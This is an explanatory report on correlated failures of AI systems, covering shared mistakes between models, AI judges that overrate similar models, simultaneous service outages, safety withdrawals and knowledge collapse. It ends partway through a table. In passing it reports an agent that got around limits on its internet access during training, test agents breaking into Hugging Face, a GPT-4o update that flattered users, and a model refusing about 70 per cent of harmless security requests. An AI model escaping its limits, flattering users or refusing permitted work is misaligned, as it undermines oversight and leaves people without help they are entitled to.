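N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from averaging several estimates. If ten forecasters make unrelated errors of similar size, some guess too high and others too low, and the variance of their average is a tenth of one forecaster's. Any error they share stays in the average, however many forecasters there are. With correlation ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N of one forecaster's, and the formula gives the number of independent forecasters who would do equally well.

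*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ for small open models that chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about popular misconceptions. Ten copies of one model had an average correlation of 0.679, so their effective number is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4.

| | Correlation ρ | Ten are worth | Upper limit for any number |
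|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 0.679 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Models from different families | 0.396 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ, which is why adding more copies helps so little. Begin and colleagues also had copies of a model bet against one another in a simulated prediction market, where prices combine the traders' opinions. The market was right on 66 to 70 per cent of questions whether it had five traders or forty, while a single copy was right on 70 per cent.

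By the same formula, the three models in Spiro's study are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro puts it at about 1.3.

A clinic that uses a second program as a backup needs to know how often both programs fail on the same scan. If each fails with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p). Two programs that each misread 1 scan in 200 would both misread the same scan once in 40,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.396, the figure Begin and colleagues found for models from different families, this would happen about once in 500. The second program would still catch about three-fifths of the first one's mistakes, but double failures would be about 80 times as common as the clinic would expect from multiplying the two failure rates.

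The correlation in that example comes from hard questions that the models often got wrong, and rare mistakes might be either more or less correlated than these. The questions also dealt with misconceptions common on the internet, which would have been in most models' training data. A clinic would need to measure ρ for its own programs on its own kind of scan.

### How to find models that fail differently

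A clinic looking for two programs that make different mistakes can judge them by little except their suppliers' names, because comparing them on mistakes takes a large set of scans with known diagnoses. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether the way language models write could predict which ones fail in the same cases.

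Tieman and Markou collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression, which shrinks text by finding repeated patterns. If two texts take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share patterns. Tieman and Markou also compressed copies of the answers with the characters in random order, which let them remove any similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often. The remaining similarity was in how the models put text together.

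They then looked at the models' mistakes on ten unrelated tests, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they accounted for wrong answers that nearly every model tends to choose. The rate of shared mistakes beyond chance was 0.167 among the fifth of model pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086, about half, among the fifth whose writing differed most. Similarity of meaning did not help identify pairs that shared fewer mistakes. The rate was 0.141 for pairs whose answers differed least in meaning and 0.139 for those that differed most.

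Two models can produce different outputs and still make the same mistakes. The compression measure is promising because it needs no answer key, but it only weakly predicts how many mistakes a particular pair will share. After adjustment for accuracy and meaning, its rank correlation with shared mistakes averaged −0.216, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance.

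### Programs written separately by people

Long before language models existed, engineers asked whether different people make the same mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s, some proposed N-version programming, in which several teams would each write the same critical program, all the versions would run at once, and the majority's answer would count. The Airbus A310 used two separately developed programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed. N-version programming could make software much more reliable if separate teams make unrelated mistakes.

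In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to work alone on a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran 27 programs on a million random inputs.

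Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were unrelated, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had not copied from one another. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave similar answers, and people tend to make similar mistakes on hard problems. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to attacks on the experiment by supporters of N-version programming.

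Both sides of the argument about AI can cite the experiment. Sceptics can say that shared mistakes are nothing new, since people make them too. Critics can say that if even people who never spoke to each other make the same mistakes, models trained on much of the same text probably will too.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original instructions to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Their 69 attempts used five agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

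More than half of these 48 programs made no mistake in a million inputs, a better record than the students'. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Even when two imperfect programs came from different agents, they often failed on exactly the same inputs, as 87 of 158 such pairs did.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a straight line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the programs reported that the points did not fit when they did. Programs from several agents, in all three languages, failed on this part of the task.

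Ron and colleagues nonetheless consider the results good news for N-version programming. When they let every group of three programs vote, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake in geometry. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their three programs had made that mistake.

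Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the same pattern on a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88 to 91 per cent. This was 44 per cent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' mistakes had been unrelated. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

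In all these cases, having several versions reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. A company could reasonably use three models where a mistake is expensive, but their agreement would be a poor reason to dismiss the last programmer who understands the geometry.

### When one AI system marks another's work

Many developers now use a language model to judge the answers of other models, because having people read them all would take too long and cost too much. Models tend to score their own answers too highly, so developers often choose a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues tested whether this removes the bias.

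Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This was partly because the similar models were often better, but the link remained for all nine judges after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, the largest of three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a much larger Meta model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Meta model had scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

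Shared mistakes can explain the bias without any loyalty between models. If a judge mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, it will accept that answer from any model that makes the same mistake. It will also reject a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found both effects, with judges overrating models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrating stronger ones.

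This is a serious problem for AI as a source of verification, because a checker is worth most on the mistakes its user cannot see. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older formula from software engineering to AI systems that write code and check it:

Chance a flaw escapes = average chance of making it × average chance of missing it + covariance

The covariance measures how far the writer and the reviewer have trouble with the same tasks. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its programs and an AI reviewer misses 20 per cent of mistakes. If their difficulties are unrelated, 1 per cent of programs still contain a mistake after review. But suppose half the tasks are hard. On those, the writer makes a mistake in 9 per cent of programs and the reviewer misses 36 per cent of mistakes, while on easy tasks the figures are 1 and 4 per cent. The averages are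 still 5 and 20 per cent, but about 1.6 per cent of programs now contain a mistake after review, nearly all of them on hard tasks.

Human writers and reviewers have this problem as well. Ghanem worries that two systems with similar training will overlook the same flaws, as well as find the same things hard. If a model tends to write a certain flaw because it resembles normal code, a similar model will tend to miss it in review for the same reason. He notes that nobody has yet measured this across AI systems that write, defend and attack the same software, but he proposes a simple test. A company could compare how often its AI reviewer misses the AI writer's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from other sources. If it misses the writer's mistakes more often, the two share blind spots.

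Such a test would be useful at the software company described earlier, where automated reviews spread while human review declined. The number of reviews measures how much checking the company did, but not how much of it was independent.

The bias also has limits. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study had to rely on their own knowledge, but checking an answer can be much easier than producing one. A model that cannot solve an equation may still be able to check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. The danger is greatest for judgments that cannot be tested this way, such as whether a diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

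### Algorithmic monoculture

Shared mistakes can also do harm when nobody is using one system to check another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that many employers can each have good reason to rank applicants with the same algorithm, because it is more accurate than their own judgment, and yet end up with worse staff as a group.

A second assessment adds information. If two firms use the same ranking, the first hires the top applicant and the second hires the next on the list. If the second firm makes its own assessment, it may spot a good applicant whom the first ranking placed too low. Even a slightly less accurate assessment can therefore be more useful to the firms as a group than sharing one ranking, because its mistakes are different.

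Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés. Each firm used a randomly assigned language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. Even with 20 firms, about a fifth of the applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, fewer than 1 in 300 would have got none. But perfectly accurate firms filling identical jobs would all interview the same quarter and reject everyone else, so exclusion alone does not show that the models made mistakes.

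Other work finds that the harm is limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a hiring market's worst-case loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of market it models. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier theory in which applicants gain on average, because those who receive several offers can choose among them.

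These results, like Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture, concern who gets which job, so they are of little use for judging a hospital's backup. A second judgment is valuable in a hospital because of the few cases that the first one gets wrong, and the average loss could be small even if the loss on those cases is large.

### Ways to get a more independent check

Mixing models from different families is the easiest remedy, and the evidence suggests it partly works. It cut the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 in Begin and colleagues' tests and made voting more effective in Nogueira's. Begin and colleagues also tried a cheaper method, which did nearly as well. They told ten copies of one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a specialist, and the copies' effective number rose from about 1.6 to 2.1 with no loss of accuracy. But developers train on much of the same public text,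 and some build their models from the same base, so the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent.

Tools that work in a completely different way can be far more independent. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. It doesn't rely on a learned idea of what good code looks like, so it cannot share a language model's mistakes about that. Machine-checked proofs have the same advantage. Ghanem argues that the weakness of such tools is their limited coverage. A fuzzer finds crashes but not a payroll rule that pays people the wrong amount, and no tool can tell whether the instructions were right in the first place. In clinics, a biopsy can expose a mistake that two scan-reading programs share because it examines tissue instead of images, but a clinic cannot biopsy everyone whose scan looks normal.

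People are the third possibility, though sceptics can fairly ask why they would be more independent. Doctors read the same textbooks, and Knight and Leveson's students failed together without any AI. Ghanem argues that human reviewers need to make different mistakes from the machine they are checking, even if they are not independent of one another. People learn in a different way from machines, and from different experience, but he concedes that the difference in mistakes has to be measured for each pairing of person and machine.

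A person's independence is also easy to lose. A radiologist who sees the program's marks before forming her own view may accept its mistakes, as some radiologists did when they were given wrong suggestions on mammograms. She is then no longer an independent check, even if her training differs from the program's. Recording her own reading first preserves some of that independence, but only if she can still read a scan well enough to disagree with the program. This is a reason to keep human skill even if AI is more accurate. A doctor who is somewhat less accurate than a second program may still catch more of the first program's mistakes if she tends to make different ones.

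### Whether shared mistakes increase as models improve

Among models tested by early 2025, more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. In more accurate groups, the models' mistakes overlapped further beyond what chance would produce. Kim and colleagues found the same trend on their three datasets. Harder questions explained little of the trend in Goel and colleagues' data. Faulty answer keys could explain part of it, because as models make fewer real mistakes, correct answers marked wrong become a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

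Training may be another cause. Developers commonly make a model more agreeable to use by adjusting it towards answers that people or other models have preferred. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one nearly nine times larger.

The studies compared strong and weak models at a single point in time, and most of those models are now out of date. None of the studies gave successive generations of models the same test with a reliable answer key, so it is unclear whether the correlation is still rising among the newest systems.

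A rise would not necessarily mean more failures. Two models can become more alike in their mistakes while making far fewer of them, as in this invented example:

| | Earlier pair | Later pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Both wrong on the same case | 17.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of one model's mistakes that the other also makes | 58% | 72% |

Patients would be much safer with the later pair, which supports the sceptics. But in the later pair, the second model would catch only 28 per cent of the first model's mistakes, compared with 42 per cent in the earlier pair. The remaining mistakes would be rarer and harder for another AI system to find. Doctors would also have less and less reason to look for them, because they would see the two models agree on almost every scan.

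## Whether AI fails at the moments when people need a fallback

A clinic could buy two scan-reading programs that seldom make the same mistakes and still find both unavailable on the day a bus crash fills its waiting room. Average reliability figures don't measure this risk, so the clinic needs to know what makes AI services fail and whether those causes tend to coincide with emergencies.

A supplier's computers may break down, or the supplier may withdraw a model that it considers unsafe. An emergency may differ so much from past ones that the AI misjudges it, and an attacker may create an emergency and cut people off from AI at the same time. Breakdowns are the easiest of these failures to study because AI companies publish records of them.

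### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the most widely used AI services, began to fail within an hour and a half of one another. Outages of a single service are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

The times below are in Pacific Time and come from the companies' incident records, as reported by Tauschek (2026) in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* and Ticong (2026) in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. The explanations are the companies' own.

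| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:26 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 | 9:55 | A routing error |

Other outlets give slightly different times, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts OpenAI's recovery at 9:15. In New York, the trouble lasted from about 9:30 a.m. until after 1 p.m., most of a working morning.

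Ticong counts 93 minutes when all three services had problems at once, from the start of OpenAI's incident until Claude recovered. The period when a user could reach none of them was probably shorter. OpenAI fixed the routing error after about 34 minutes, although Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a second period of errors followed. Most Claude models were also working again by 8:49, according to 9to5Google's *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*.

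Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, reported that SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is one such partner, having agreed earlier in the year to use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis that supplies it with more than 300 megawatts. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, which is consistent with a fault in Memphis affecting both.

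But if Anthropic had the whole of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running on other computers. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX rented the site out after struggling to link it to two other campuses more than ten miles away. A single fault would probably have had to reach more than one site, perhaps through a shared power supply or network. Anthropic also runs Claude on other companies' computers, including Amazon's and Google's. It found the cause of its problem within 15 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log. But publicly it mentioned only an infrastructure issue and named no outside provider, as CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes.

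OpenAI's routing error has no known connection with Memphis. The large cloud companies and Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, reported no fault that would explain all three failures. The outages are evidence that rival services can fail at the same time, but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

### When the backup fails because everyone needs it

ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. ITPro reports that some people on social media suspected that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's explanation does not mention extra traffic, so this is a guess.

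However, one service's failure can overload others even if they share no equipment. Suppose three services each have 100 users and room for 120. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two as fallbacks, each of those now has 150 users and may fail as well. Tauschek points out that software can make this worse by automatically repeating every failed request or redirecting it to another provider.

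Something similar may have happened on 4 June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search engine Perplexity all went down on the same morning. TechCrunch suggested at the time that users leaving ChatGPT had swamped the other two. On 3 September 2026, complaints about a fourth service, Google's Gemini, rose between about 7:45 and 8:15, almost exactly when OpenAI had its routing error. People may have turned to Gemini when ChatGPT failed, but a network fault affecting both services could also explain the timing. Google never confirmed an outage, though it acknowledged a problem with newly created access keys for developers, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

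People could also lose a service they had never heard of. The outage tracker Pingoru (2026) reports that Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had trouble for two and a quarter hours and blamed a fault at Anthropic. A programmer could in principle have chosen another model, but Ticong notes that many products cannot switch automatically unless engineers have set this up beforehand. She suggests that companies test their plans by removing their usual model and checking whether staff can finish the same task with the backup.

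### How one fault reaches several companies

Engineers later established what caused earlier failures of cloud services, which rent out computers and storage over the internet. In June 2025 Google Cloud sent a faulty settings update around the world within seconds, and many of its services returned errors for about three hours. Some of Cloudflare's services also failed because they kept data with an outside supplier that the Google fault had disrupted. Tauschek observes that a customer who had bought from both companies to be safe could therefore have lost service from both.

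That October, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, Slack, Snapchat and Amazon's own shop. A clinic using ChatGPT would have had no reason to think it depended on Amazon.

A fault can also disable the tools people need to repair it. When an Amazon employee accidentally shut down too many storage servers in 2017, the company could not use the control panel for its public status page, because the panel relied on the same storage. When Facebook cut itself off from the internet in 2021, its internal tools also went down, which slowed the repair.

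Safeguards can also cause disruption. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's suppliers disrupted ChatGPT and other services (OpenAI, 2026). As the services recovered, the supplier's automatic defences against attack caused a second wave of disruption, and the whole incident lasted nearly seven hours. In another incident, OpenAI undid a faulty update and restored service, but an undetected bug in its deployment system brought the problem back. Much like the operators Bainbridge described, the engineers needed to understand systems that were behaving unexpectedly.

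These faults removed several fallbacks at once, but none was caused by a busy hospital or a storm, and they happened at times unrelated to most people's emergencies.

### Ookla's count of disruption days

Ookla, the company behind the outage-tracking site Downdetector, counted bad days for four AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. A service had a "high-signal disruption day" when Americans reported more than ten times as many problems with it as on its median day. Ookla counted each service separately, so one calendar day could count up to four times. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the results:

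| Quarter | Disruption days, all four services |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 6 |
| October–December 2025 | 16 |
| January–March 2026 | 51 |

The apparent collapse in reliability may reflect Claude's growth, since Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days. Ookla calculated each median over 471 days from January 2025 to April 2026. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, when it had far fewer users, so its median was low compared with its traffic a year later. In March 2026, a modest fault could pass the threshold because more people were there to notice it.

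The other three services had 12 disruption days between them in early 2026, up from a small base of at most six a year earlier. ChatGPT had only two, and its usual number of daily reports was lower in April 2026 than in April 2025.

nocode.tech, a site for people who build apps without programming, cautions that Ookla's count does not measure uptime, the share of time for which a service works. A ten-minute failure at noon may draw more reports than three hours of trouble at night. For the question of timing, this is partly an advantage, because people report a failure only if they were trying to use the service. But the reports don't show whether they wanted it for a stroke patient or a birthday poem.

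The companies' own figures are more reassuring. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported 99.64 per cent uptime for ChatGPT over 90 days and Anthropic 99.4 per cent for Claude's website, or about eight and 13 hours of downtime. If the two failed independently at those rates, they would be down together for about three minutes in 90 days, but on 3 September both had problems for an hour and a half.

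That morning does not show that their failures usually coincide. It attracted attention because it was so unusual, and a fair estimate would need years of records. Outages at two services can also overlap without a shared fault if both tend to fail in busy working hours, when demand is high and engineers are making changes. The overlap would still harm a clinic, because it is open in those hours too.

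Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) quotes Ookla's lead analyst, Luke Kehoe, as saying that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone". He reasons that a business using AI can suffer from faults at the AI company as well as in the cloud beneath it. A scan-reading program on a clinic's own computers avoids both, though it still needs electricity and someone to maintain it.

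### Withdrawal for safety

Engineers usually repair a breakdown within hours, but a company that stops a model because it is unsafe may not know when it can bring the model back. It also stops the model for everyone at once, including customers who have had no trouble with it.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Tool use lets a model act through other software, for instance by searching the web or running a program. The Press Trust of India linked the decision to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training. News agencies described the step mainly as a pause in training, which delays future models but doesn't affect a clinic that uses an existing one. Losing tool use would matter more to a business that relied on agents, because a model without tools can still answer questions but can't open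 files or change code.

Users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 faced a more direct loss when the model was suspended after its launch. It was back in service by 3 September, because Cursor listed it that morning among the models returning errors.

Withdrawing an AI model does little damage if the supplier can replace it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. Users got the previous version back and could keep working. Italy's ban on ChatGPT left people without an official replacement, and many of them apparently got around the block, which a hospital could hardly rely on its staff to do with patients' records.

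When a supplier withdraws a model for safety reasons, the timing has no obvious connection with how busy a clinic is, and the supplier can sometimes give notice, whereas data centres fail without warning. A withdrawal is more likely to coincide with an emergency when AI itself causes the emergency. If criminals used a model to attack hospitals, its maker might restrict it at the moment when the hospitals' security staff wanted to use it.

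### Unfamiliar events

An AI system that is running normally can also fail in an emergency unlike anything in its training data. For example, the sepsis program that performed poorly in Andrew Wong's 2021 study was running in many American hospitals when covid arrived. Wong and colleagues examined 24 of these hospitals and found that the program's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in the first weeks, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were probably justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But fever and fast breathing were now often caused by covid, and the program had been trained on patients who did not have it.

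Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in a medical journal in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had switched the program off in April 2020 because of false alerts. The pandemic had increased the need for attention and made the program worse at providing it. The harm was limited because nurses and doctors were still watching the patients.

New AI programs did not fill the gap quickly. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed research published between January and October 2020 on AI systems for detecting covid in chest X-rays and CT scans. They examined 62 studies in detail and judged none of the systems fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Within weeks of the first cases, radiologists in China had published descriptions of the disease's typical appearance. They could do this from a few dozen patients, while the developers needed thousands of reliably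 labelled scans.

Newer models learn from far broader material and can look things up, so they may cope better. Their answers about current events give some indication of whether they do. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters, led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, assessed about 3,000 answers from four AI assistants to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and a major accuracy problem, such as an invented detail or outdated information, in 20 per cent. Some assistants still named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

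Assistants do better on settled facts. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 90 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short questions whose answers do not change, such as the year someone won a prize. The comparison with the broadcasters' figures is rough, because a question about a trade dispute needs a longer answer with more room for mistakes. The broadcasters also marked answers down for poor sourcing, and they have a commercial interest in showing that chatbots handle news badly.

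Speed makes the problem worse. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok whether videos of the fighting were real. The Digital Forensic Research Lab, part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave contradictory answers about the same AI-generated video of a bombed airport, sometimes within a minute. Someone who asked only once would have received a confident answer, with no sign that Grok had told others the opposite.

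Search does not solve this on its own, because in the first hours of a crisis the web may hold more rumours than reliable reports. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests leading chatbots by asking them about false claims circulating online. In August 2024 the chatbots repeated the false claim 18 per cent of the time and declined to answer 31 per cent of the time. A year later, with web search more widely available, they repeated the false claim 35 per cent of the time and never declined to answer, though a refusal would at least have prompted people to look elsewhere. NewsGuard chose claims that were likely to mislead, so ordinary users would see fewer errors.

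All of these tests used models that their makers have since replaced. Journalists also make mistakes, and often have to correct their early reports of a shooting or an earthquake. A fair comparison would give current models and experienced editors the same reports in the same hour, then score their answers against what turned out to be true.

### Attack

A cyberattack can create an emergency and remove the AI that people would use to deal with it. In May 2021 criminals locked the computer files of Ireland's public health service. To stop the damage from spreading, the service switched off all its computer systems. Doctors went back to pen and paper, and some radiologists had to read scans at the machines that had taken them, without the patient's earlier images for comparison. Restoring all the servers took about four months.

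An AI program on the hospitals' own network would have been useless in those first days, however reliable its supplier. A cloud service might still have been running, but the hospitals had no safe way to send scans to it. The radiologists could work because their skill did not depend on the network. The interruption lasted much longer than the failures of 3 September and affected a whole country's hospitals at once, so sending patients to the next town would not always have helped.

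AI can now also carry out attacks. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of AI models. The evaluation organisation METR later estimated that about 700 agents were involved. METR mainly investigated why the agents behaved as they did, so its work provides little evidence about which tools helped the defenders.

A commercial model may refuse to help defenders during such an attack. They have to show it the intruder's code and ask what the code does, but AI companies train their models to reject requests that look like hacking, and a model cannot easily distinguish a defender from an attacker. In 2024 Manish Bhatt and colleagues at Meta tested models with security requests that sounded dangerous but were harmless. One model refused about 70 per cent of them, while most of the others refused fewer than 15 per cent.

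AI companies have tried to separate defenders from attackers by checking users' identities. In February 2026, OpenAI began giving approved security workers access with fewer restrictions. That works for people who have applied in advance, but a small hospital under attack on a Saturday night may have nobody who did. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer without a supplier's permission, but someone must have downloaded it before the attack and know how to use it.

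### The failures of November 2026

In mid-November 2026 Microsoft's office software failed. Soon afterwards the FAA, the US aviation regulator, halted flights nationwide for several hours. Several large American banks also had trouble with their online services. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, write that many people quickly blamed AI, suspecting that companies had let it write their software and could not repair the software when it broke.

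Nobody has established whether AI fails at the moments when people need a fallback. Officials blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable for the halt to flights. Hanna and Muldowney say that the Microsoft outage left 430 million people unable to work for a day, but that is close to the number of paid business users Microsoft had already reported, so the figure is probably a count of its customers rather than of the people who stopped working.

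Hanna and Muldowney think the cause of the outages is more likely to be technical debt, a buildup of hurried software that nobody has gone back to improve or explain. In their view, companies that adopt AI to produce code faster also cut staff and neglect this repair work, so the remaining engineers know less about the older systems. If they are right, AI contributed to the outages even if it wrote none of the faulty code.

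If Hanna and Muldowney are right, the failures are a case of depleted human reserves, but their essay gives no figures for any of the organisations involved. Large computer systems also broke down regularly before companies used AI to write code, as Amazon's accident in 2017 shows. To test the explanation, investigators would need to know who or what wrote the faulty part, how many people still understood it and whether the repair took longer than similar past repairs. Hanna and Muldowney want Congress to investigate the FAA's failure and doubt that private companies will publish such details.

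The halt to flights also shows why some failures do little harm. The FAA could keep aircraft on the ground until the system worked again, which delayed passengers but put nobody in danger.

### Why most emergencies leave AI working

Sceptics can point out that a road accident or a heart attack has no effect on a distant data centre. If Claude's website is down 0.6 per cent of the time and emergencies strike at random, it will be working during about 994 out of every 1,000 of them. Most breakdowns are also short, and a business that can wait a few hours needs no human reserve for those. The three services recovered within four hours on 3 September, and even OpenAI's long disruption in June 2025 lasted only about 15 hours.

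International Business Times reports suggestions that companies keep smaller open models on their own computers for work that cannot wait. This protects well against breakdowns and withdrawals, because no supplier can switch such a model off. It protects less well against unfamiliar events, since a local model may make the same mistakes as the one it replaces. A local model also would not have helped the Irish hospitals if it had been on the computers they had to switch off.

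AI can also be most useful during an emergency. In October 2025, while Melissa was still a tropical storm in the Caribbean, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center predicted that it would rapidly become a major hurricane and turn towards Jamaica. A new AI model from Google DeepMind was among their reasons for such a bold forecast. Melissa struck Jamaica a few days later as a category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind, and the early warning gave people time to prepare. Over the whole season, Google's model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms more accurately than the main American physics-based model.

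The forecasters compared Google's model with physics-based models and used their own judgment, so they had other ways of noticing if it was wrong. But the model had clearly improved their work on a day when failure would have killed people, whereas critics fear that AI will fail at such moments.

An experiment by Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues, also published in 2025, helps explain when to expect this. They trained an AI weather model on past weather but left out every storm of category 3 or above, then asked it to forecast category 5 storms. It consistently underestimated their strength. When they left out strong storms from only one ocean, the model could forecast strong storms there because it had learned from those elsewhere. An emergency that is new to the people living through it can therefore resemble events in an AI's training data, but the model's forecasts were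 falsely reassuring for storms stronger than any it was trained on.

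## Whether AI depends on the human knowledge it replaces

Daly's objection about machines and natural resources is relevant to the fourth condition for harmless depletion, that a substitute must not depend on the reserve it replaces. A scan-reading program can keep using the labels that radiologists made before they retired, but it will get worse if scanners or diseases change and nobody is left to label new scans.

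### The knowledge-collapse model

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even if everyone behaves sensibly. In the model, a good decision requires both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is shared by a whole profession, such as how a disease develops. Context-specific knowledge concerns the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. For example, a doctor who observes the symptoms but does not understand the disease cannot treat it.

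When a doctor works hard at a difficult case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. She benefits from what she learns about the patient, but the benefit of adding to general knowledge is spread over everyone, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. If AI gives her good advice about the patient, she studies the case less, which is reasonable, and her patient is no worse off. But the profession learns less from her and from every other doctor who does the same.

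In its simplest version, the model comes down to three equations:

Chance of a good decision = P(X) × P(Y)

Y = Y₀ + a × e + A

1 / X(next) = 1 / (X + b × N × e) + d

X is the stock of general knowledge and Y is what the doctor knows about the case. Both measure precision, and P is the chance that an estimate of that precision comes close enough to the truth. Y is the sum of what she already knew (Y₀), what she learns through effort (a × e) and the accuracy of the AI's advice (A). The third equation gives the stock that the next cohort inherits. N people add to it through their effort, and d reduces it as the world changes and old knowledge becomes less relevant.

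Each person chooses the effort e that maximizes the chance of a good decision minus the cost of the effort. The cost is e^α / α, and when α is close to 1, people adjust their effort sharply as the reward changes. Effort becomes more worthwhile as general knowledge grows and less worthwhile as AI advice improves.

### An invented example

Suppose that α is 1.2, a and Y₀ are 1, d is 0.1, and the group is large enough to add up to 10 units of general knowledge per cohort without AI. These numbers are invented to show how the mechanism works and are not estimates. The table gives the long-run result for AI of different accuracy:

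| Accuracy of AI advice (A) | Stock of general knowledge (X) | General part right | Specific part right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
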